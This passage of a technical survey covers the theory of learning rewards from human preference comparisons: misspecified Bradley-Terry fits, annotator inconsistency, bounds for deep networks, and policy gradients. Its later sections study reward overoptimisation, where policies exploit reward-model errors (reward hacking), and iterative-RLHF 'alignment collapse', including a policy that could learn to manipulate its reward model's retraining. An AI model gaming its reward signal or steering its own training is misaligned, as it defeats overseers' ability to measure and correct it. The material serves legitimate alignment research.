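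The choice of model also affects what can be learned from comparisons. Adding 2 to every step's reward turns the van's −1 per step into +1, so the best policy becomes driving around forever. Under the standard model, this change doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, so the labels can't rule it out. It does change clip regret, because the best behaviour changes. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, preferences based on clip regret always identify the optimal policies. The proof also covers random outcomes, where it assumes that people favour the better decision even if it turned out badly. A judge like that would settle the earlier problem of the safe action and the gamble.

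With about 18 to 90 human preferences, clip regret led to a near-optimal policy more often than the standard model did. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one, though clip regret usually scored slightly higher. However, the standard model did worse than random behaviour without some pairs that Knox and colleagues had collected specifically to help it. Clip regret is harder to use because it requires the optimal values under every candidate reward, which Knox and colleagues approximate.

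The two models are equivalent when judges compare complete replies to one prompt, because the replies start from the same state, the dynamics are deterministic and nothing happens after the reply. The difference matters for robots and games, and perhaps for conversations, where a judge may prefer a reply because of its effect on later turns.

### What a misspecified model recovers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that, even if the Bradley-Terry model is false, up to constants its usual loss equals

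the average, over the compared pairs, of KL(true win probability ‖ predicted win probability).

With unlimited data, the fit finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If some Bradley-Terry reward in the class matches the true rates, it fits best whatever the weights are. If none does, the weights determine which pairs the model gets right.

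The fit to the previous section's cyclic preferences depended on these weights, and the three groups in the Borda example show that a fit can depend on them even without a cycle.

| Pair | True win rate of the first reply | Fit with equal numbers of comparisons | Fit with 100 times as many of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 46% | 60% |
| A against C | 60% | 74% | 79% |
| B against C | 90% | 76% | 71% |

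The equal plan ranks B first and the lopsided plan ranks A first. More labels make each estimate more precise but don't make the two agree. When the model is misspecified, the reward a learner estimates can therefore depend on which pairs it queries. Under the assumptions of the earlier sections, choosing informative pairs or sampling from the latest policy leads to the same reward, only sooner.

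Pukdee and colleagues also give a case in which the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. Suppose an engineer builds each pair by drawing the "preferred" reply from a good generator and, independently, the "rejected" one from a bad generator. The reward then equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' probabilities of writing the reply. If the good generator writes a reply 20% of the time and the bad one 5%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. Despite the perfect fit, this reward reflects human preferences only to the extent that the difference between the generators does.

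### Answers that change

All these results assume stable win probabilities. A judge's mood can vary without breaking this assumption if it follows a fixed rule, but a change in standards between sessions or interfaces changes the probabilities themselves. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), standard practice assumes even more. It treats judgments from different annotators, wordings and settings as interchangeable, so that one label per pair is enough.

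Researchers rarely check for such changes. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in an archive of language research reported whether annotators gave the same answer twice. One recent exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which ten people judged the same pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Choices first marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models.

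Inconsistency of this kind can occur even when preferences haven't changed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person who prefers one reply with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 61% for a reward gap of 1 and 79% for a gap of 2, so the model predicts frequent reversals on close pairs. Close pairs are also the most informative about reward gaps, so dropping them from training data would lose useful information.

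Wording effects are harder to reconcile with the model because they shift the average answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) asked 15 people to rate how harmful prompts were on a scale from 1 to 100, including two pairs of prompts that differed only in surface wording. The average rating moved by 17.7 points between wordings, though the shift was statistically significant for only one pair. The paper also reports that only about 13% of participants moved by 15 points or more on either pair, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average. This is weak evidence about the labels used in RLHF, because the survey covered only 15 people and two pairs and collected ratings instead of comparisons.

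*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concludes that feedback reflects both people's latent preferences and the interface that collects them. Knox and colleagues suspect that training people or changing the question could lead them to judge either decisions or outcomes. An engineer could measure the effect of wording by having annotators repeat some comparisons with the same wording and others with new wording. Random error would lower agreement equally in both sets, so any further drop in the reworded set would be due to the wording.

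## Do the bounds apply to deep networks?

Even if a single consistent judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, a trained neural network violates most of the theorems' assumptions about the learner.

| Assumption | In a trained network |
|---|---|
| Known, fixed features, or a small eluder dimension | Training changes the features, and the eluder dimension can be exponential in the number of inputs |
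| The function class contains the true reward (realizability) | There is no way to check. A larger network makes it more plausible, but also makes the class harder to learn |
| The learner finds the exact maximum of the likelihood | Gradient methods find a good fit, which may not be the best one |
| The learner computes the best policy for a given reward | Engineers improve an existing policy by gradient steps |

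The third assumption matters little for linear rewards. Their log-likelihood has no local peaks below the maximum, and the proof by Zhu and colleagues also covers a fit slightly below the maximum, with a slightly larger error. The first and last assumptions are more serious. Zhu and colleagues name both as open problems in their conclusion: a theory of the whole procedure from pretraining to fine-tuning, and valid confidence bounds for features that change during training.

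The same gap exists when rewards are numerical. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that sharp and complete results exist only in relatively basic settings, and they focus on problems with finitely many states and actions.

### The eluder dimension of one unit

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, prove that a single such unit with d inputs has an eluder dimension of at least

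(R/(4ε))^(d/2),

where R limits the size of the weights and ε is the smallest difference that counts as a surprise. Dong, Yang and Ma proved the same result independently in 2021.

The construction for R = 2 goes as follows:

1. Choose inputs u₁, …, u_m of length 1 such that the inner product of any two is at most 1 − ε.
2. For each uᵢ, take the unit fᵢ(x) = max(⟨uᵢ, x⟩ − (1 − ε), 0). It outputs ε at uᵢ and zero at all the other chosen inputs.
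3. Suppose the learner has tested u₁, …, u_(k−1) and seen zero each time. Both f_k and the function that is zero everywhere fit these data perfectly, but they differ by ε at u_k.

The eluder dimension is therefore at least m. The first step requires only that the inputs be at least √(2ε) apart, and a sphere in d dimensions has room for at least (1/(2ε))^(d/2) such points. With ε = 0.1, a circle has room for 13. For the same ε, the formula gives a lower bound of about 10 million points in 20 dimensions and about 10¹⁴³¹ in 4,096 dimensions, so a regret bound that contains this number is useless.

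The flat part of the unit causes the problem. The earlier bound for a link applied to d features grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest slopes, so it gives no finite limit when the smallest slope is zero. A leaky unit has a slope of 0.1 instead of zero on its negative side, so the bound is about 100d, up to a logarithmic factor. This result covers only a single unit, not a network.

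However, the eluder dimension can be much smaller than the number of linear features needed to represent a class of functions. A parity function multiplies together a chosen subset of d inputs, each +1 or −1. Representing all parities as increasing functions of linear features takes about 2^(d/2) features, but their eluder dimension is at most d. Regret bounds based on the eluder dimension therefore extend beyond linear models, though not to ordinary networks.

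A large eluder dimension makes a bound useless, but it doesn't always mean that learning is hard. Learning is hard in the construction because, if the true reward is one of the units fᵢ, every reply far from uᵢ scores zero and the learner has to search for the good one. But the learner loses only ε until it finds that reply, and the inputs are spread over the whole sphere. Real prompts and replies probably occupy a much smaller region. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful text usually lie near a low-dimensional surface.

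### A numerical test of the linear bound

Suppose an engineer freezes a language model and trains only a last layer with d = 4,096 inputs, so the features really are fixed. The training data are n = 50,000 comparisons, and all rewards lie between −5 and 5. Ignoring the allowed probability of failure, which has little effect here, the linear error bound is Cκ√(d/n), where C is an unspecified constant. The square root is 0.29, and the lemma of Zhu and colleagues, as printed, gives κ = 150, so the bound is about 43C.

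True and estimated gaps both lie between −10 and 10, so the error on a gap cannot exceed 20. The bound is uninformative unless C is below one half. The κ in the proof depends on the largest gap instead of the largest reward. Its value is 22,000, which gives a bound of 6,300.

The next table sets C to 1 and changes one or two quantities at a time.

| Change | Bound with printed κ | Bound with κ from the proof | Largest possible error |
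|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 6,300 | 20 |
| 5 million comparisons | 4.3 | 630 | 20 |
| 100 features | 6.7 | 990 | 20 |
| Rewards between −1 and 1 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Rewards between −1 and 1, and 100 features | 0.23 | 0.43 | 4 |

The bound is loose mainly because of κ, which depends on the reward range. Narrowing that range tightens the bound far more than collecting a hundred times as much data, but it assumes a different judge, one who prefers the best possible reply to the worst only 88% of the time. With the narrower range, the number of features becomes the main obstacle, and the bound is useful only if the data vary in about a hundred directions instead of thousands.

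Real reward models can do much better than this because most comparisons are not nearly certain. If the typical gap is 1, the textbook standard error is √(5.1 × 4,096/50,000), or about 0.65, so the estimate is crude but still informative. The theory doesn't explain why engineers can train all the parameters of much larger reward models on similar amounts of data and get useful results. With billions of parameters in place of 4,096 features, the formula would give a far larger standard error, and the linear theorem wouldn't apply.

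### Very wide networks

Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear rewards includes an error term that more data can't remove. This term grows with the square root of a limit on how sharply the reward curves as the parameters change, so it would vanish for a network whose output is linear in its parameters. Extremely wide networks come close to being linear in this way, because training changes each parameter so little that the output is approximately its initial value plus a linear function of the changes. The gradient at the start of training then serves as a fixed feature vector. The neural tangent kernel uses these gradients to measure the similarity between two inputs.

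Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, use this to analyse a learner that picks two options per round. It trains a network on all earlier comparisons. The first option is the one with the highest predicted reward, and the second maximises predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about its difference from the first. With an effective dimension D, which measures how many directions the gradients vary in, the leading term of the bound is

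regret ≤ Õ( κD√T ).

This has the same form as the linear bound, with D in place of d. For regret to be sublinear, D must grow more slowly than √T. Verma and colleagues note that D is larger than in the corresponding analysis for numerical rewards, because it counts all pairs of options in every round.

The remaining assumption is that the network is wide enough. The proof requires the linear approximation's error to be at most of order 1/T, and for a network of width m that error is proportional to T^(4/3)/m^(1/6). Leaving out constants, logarithms and depth, m must therefore be at least of order T¹⁴, or 10⁴² for 1,000 comparisons. Even if a sharper proof reduced this width, the approximation would still work only because the features hardly change during training, so the theorem excludes networks that learn new features.

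### Networks of ordinary depth

In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) avoid the linear approximation. They split the error into the part that comes from having only N comparisons and the distance between the true reward and the best reward the network can represent. A larger network increases the first part and reduces the second, so they choose the size that balances the two, with a depth of order √N.

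Let d be the number of inputs and β the smoothness of the true reward, roughly how many derivatives it has. The learner picks the reply with the highest estimated reward, and for large N its average shortfall is at most of order

N^( −β / [(d + 2β)(3 − 2α)] ).

The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how clear people's preferences are. When α is near 1, the best reply to almost every prompt beats each of the others by a clear margin. Setting α to 0 places no condition on the margin.

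With 10 inputs and β = 2, the bound falls like N^(−1/21) without the condition, so halving it takes about 2 million times as many comparisons. For the clearest preferences, it falls like N^(−1/7), and halving it takes 128 times as many. Clear preferences help because a reward model with moderate errors still picks the right reply when the gap is large. This benefit applies to any estimator, not only to networks.

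Without the condition, the rate is slow partly because of the proof. A direct argument bounds the chosen reply's shortfall by the sum of the estimation errors on that reply and the best one. This replaces the factor 3 in the exponent with 2, so halving the bound takes about 16,000 times as many comparisons instead of 2 million times as many.

The exponent still depends on d, however. For 4,096 inputs, it is only about 1/2,050 even with the clearest preferences, because the theorem allows any smooth reward and the number of such functions grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Language models presumably succeed because the rewards people have in mind are much simpler than an arbitrary smooth function when expressed in the features learned in pretraining, but the theorem doesn't measure this simplicity. Luo and colleagues also assume that training finds the network with the highest likelihood.

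### Stability under changes to the training data

A different approach starts from the policy instead of the reward estimate. If replacing one training example hardly changes the trained policy, a property called algorithmic stability, then the policy's performance on the training examples is a good guide to its performance on new ones. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the penalised objective, with rewards that are linear in fixed features. It proves that the best policy on n training prompts falls short of the best policy overall by order 1/√n, with no explicit dependence on the number of features.

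They also cover actual training. After T steps of gradient ascent, the shortfall is of order T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2). For stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one prompt per step, the first term is T^(−1/8). With n = 10,000 prompts, the first term shrinks to the size of the second after 10⁸ steps of gradient ascent, or 10¹⁶ steps of the stochastic version. In simulations with 24 and 32 features, the shortfall did shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

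The main assumption is that the part of any reply's feature vector lying in directions the training prompts don't cover shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The bound can also depend on dimension, despite being called dimension-free, because its constant contains one over the smallest positive eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so with k covered directions the smallest positive one is at most 1/k, and the bound is at least of order √(k/n).

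More importantly for RLHF, the learner in this analysis observes the true reward of every reply. When the prompts cover all directions, it recovers the true weights exactly from a finite number of prompts, which no learner could do from noisy comparisons. The theorem therefore describes how well a policy generalises to new prompts once a correct reward is available, and does not account for errors in the reward model.

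### Policy gradients without a reward model

Theorists can also drop the reward model and all assumptions about its function class. Zhang and Ying (2025) do this in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* with an algorithm called ZPG. Like their later Sign-SZPO, it compares the current policy with a slightly different one. ZPG runs both policies N times and has M people judge each of the N pairs of trajectories. It inverts the link function to convert each pair's share of wins into a gap in return, averages the gaps, and moves the parameters in proportion to the average.

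For a policy with d parameters, after T updates the expected squared length of the gradient is at most of order

Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd^(3/2)/√N.

The first term comes from the limited number of steps, the second from estimating win probabilities with M judgments, and the third from the randomness of trajectories. Bringing the total below ε takes on the order of d⁸H³/ε⁵ judgments, ignoring a logarithmic factor. With 10 parameters, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, that is about 10¹⁶ judgments, and with 1,000 parameters it is about 10³².

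The theorem's assumptions are closer to deep learning than those of any regret bound based on the eluder dimension. The policy can be any network whose average return changes smoothly with its parameters, the return can be non-Markovian, and nothing has to be realizable. Again, the theorem guarantees only that the policy becomes nearly stationary. It also assumes that the link function is known, an assumption Zhang and Ying removed in Sign-SZPO.

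The ZPG experiment used a small grid world in which the agent's moves sometimes reversed at random. Every update used 1,000 pairs of trajectories with 1,000 simulated judges per pair, or a million judgments. ZPG reached an average return of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for a reward model with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, 1.71 for online DPO and −4.13 for ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO did poorly because its formula relies on deterministic dynamics and it stays near a bad starting policy. ZPG's narrow lead over the reward model is weak evidence for using it in practice, where collecting a million judgments per update is infeasible.

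### Overoptimisation

In the best-known study measuring how learned rewards fail, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2022 that as a policy trained harder against a reward model, its true reward first rose and then fell. The policy finds replies that the reward model wrongly scores highly, which engineers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

A short calculation reproduces the pattern. Let r̂ be the estimated reward, r* the true one, and π_η the penalised optimum for r̂. As η grows, the average of any quantity f under π_η changes at the rate Cov(f, r̂), the covariance of f and r̂ under π_η. For f = r̂ this is a variance, so the average estimated reward never falls. For f = r*, the average true reward rises while the two rewards are positively correlated across the policy's replies, and falls once they are negatively correlated.

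Suppose replies A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a 4. The base model writes C once in a thousand replies and splits the rest equally between A and B.

| η | Share of C | Average estimated reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.76 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 2.07 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 43% | 2.84 | 1.10 |
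| 5 | 98% | 3.96 | 0.04 |

At first the policy improves by choosing A over B. Later it finds C, which the comparisons may hardly have included because the base model wrote it so rarely. The theory of fixed datasets predicts this danger, since its guarantees weaken for replies that the data cover poorly, and suggests pessimism as a remedy. It doesn't predict where the peak lies, because that depends on the size of the reward model's errors on rare replies. The theorems give only upper limits on those errors, and the limits are uninformative for large networks.

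More recent evidence suggests that the kind of judge also matters. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against language-model judges, then graded the policies with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Policies trained against judges that answered without reasoning showed severe reward hacking. Policies trained against judges that reasoned first also reached nearly the maximum training reward, but their grades from the larger model kept rising. Progress was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

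None of the theorems explains this difference, because no bound connects a judge's reasoning to the size of its errors. Saying that a reasoning judge makes smaller errors on unusual replies only restates the result. The sudden acceleration may have happened because the policies learned to write better replies, or because they found a style that both judges score highly. Grades from another language model can't show which explanation is right.

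### When the policy shapes the reward model

Engineers often respond to overoptimisation by collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest replies and retraining the reward model. In the example, the policy would write C, people would reject it, and C's estimated reward would fall. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows how this loop can fail.

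They model it as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy moves first by choosing which replies to write. The reward model then responds by fitting the labels on those replies. A change in the policy therefore affects its future reward in two ways: it changes which replies the policy writes, and it changes the data that determine the next reward model. Standard training ignores the second effect. With squared-error training, a policy that took both into account would act as if the reward of reply y were

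r̂(y) − w(y)·(r̂(y) − r*(y)),

apart from the usual penalty. Here w(y) measures how strongly raising the model's score for y would also raise its average score for the policy's replies. For example, suppose w is 0.5 for two replies. The first has an estimated reward of 5 and a true reward of 2, and the second has 4 for both. Standard training prefers the first. With the correction, their scores are 3.5 and 4, so the second wins. An equivalent formula holds for Bradley-Terry comparisons.

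Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for the failure of standard training, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting data reinforces them. They describe the policy with foresight as self-correcting, but this depends on the sign of w. If w(y) is negative, an overrated reply gets a bonus, because writing it would push the retrained reward model towards higher scores overall. The policy still maximises the reward model's score, not the true reward, so foresight could in principle teach it to manipulate the retraining. Their practical method avoids this by replacing w(y) with the squared length of the reward model's gradient at y, which can't be negative.

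The first test of the method used a task with ten-dimensional actions and a small neural reward model. Standard training moved towards the best action and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. Collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger model often helped considerably.

This fits the rest of the theory. If the function class contains the true reward, new data correct old errors, and the results on fresh comparisons explain why retraining helps. If it doesn't, the best fit depends on which pairs are in the data, and here the policy determines them. Misspecification therefore explains why the reward model keeps shifting with the policy, but it doesn't imply that the shifts must harm the policy. Gauthier and colleagues give an explicit bad equilibrium only for linear reward models. Their general derivation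 also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex and so has a single best fit, and they concede that this assumption fails for overparameterised networks.

A larger experiment trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds. A frozen copy of the same kind of model supplied the preferences. The reward model's features were frozen, so only its final classification head changed. Another language model compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

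The corrected policy won 440 comparisons with standard training and lost 256, with 121 ties. But this version of the correction used the preference oracle when choosing which replies to train on, and standard training did not. In the simpler setting with numerical labels, a strong enough correction turns the score into the true reward, so some of the gain may come from access to the oracle. A second version estimated the correction from changes between successive reward models, without using the oracle. It won 242 comparisons and lost 201, with 374 ties, which is a win rate of 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win.
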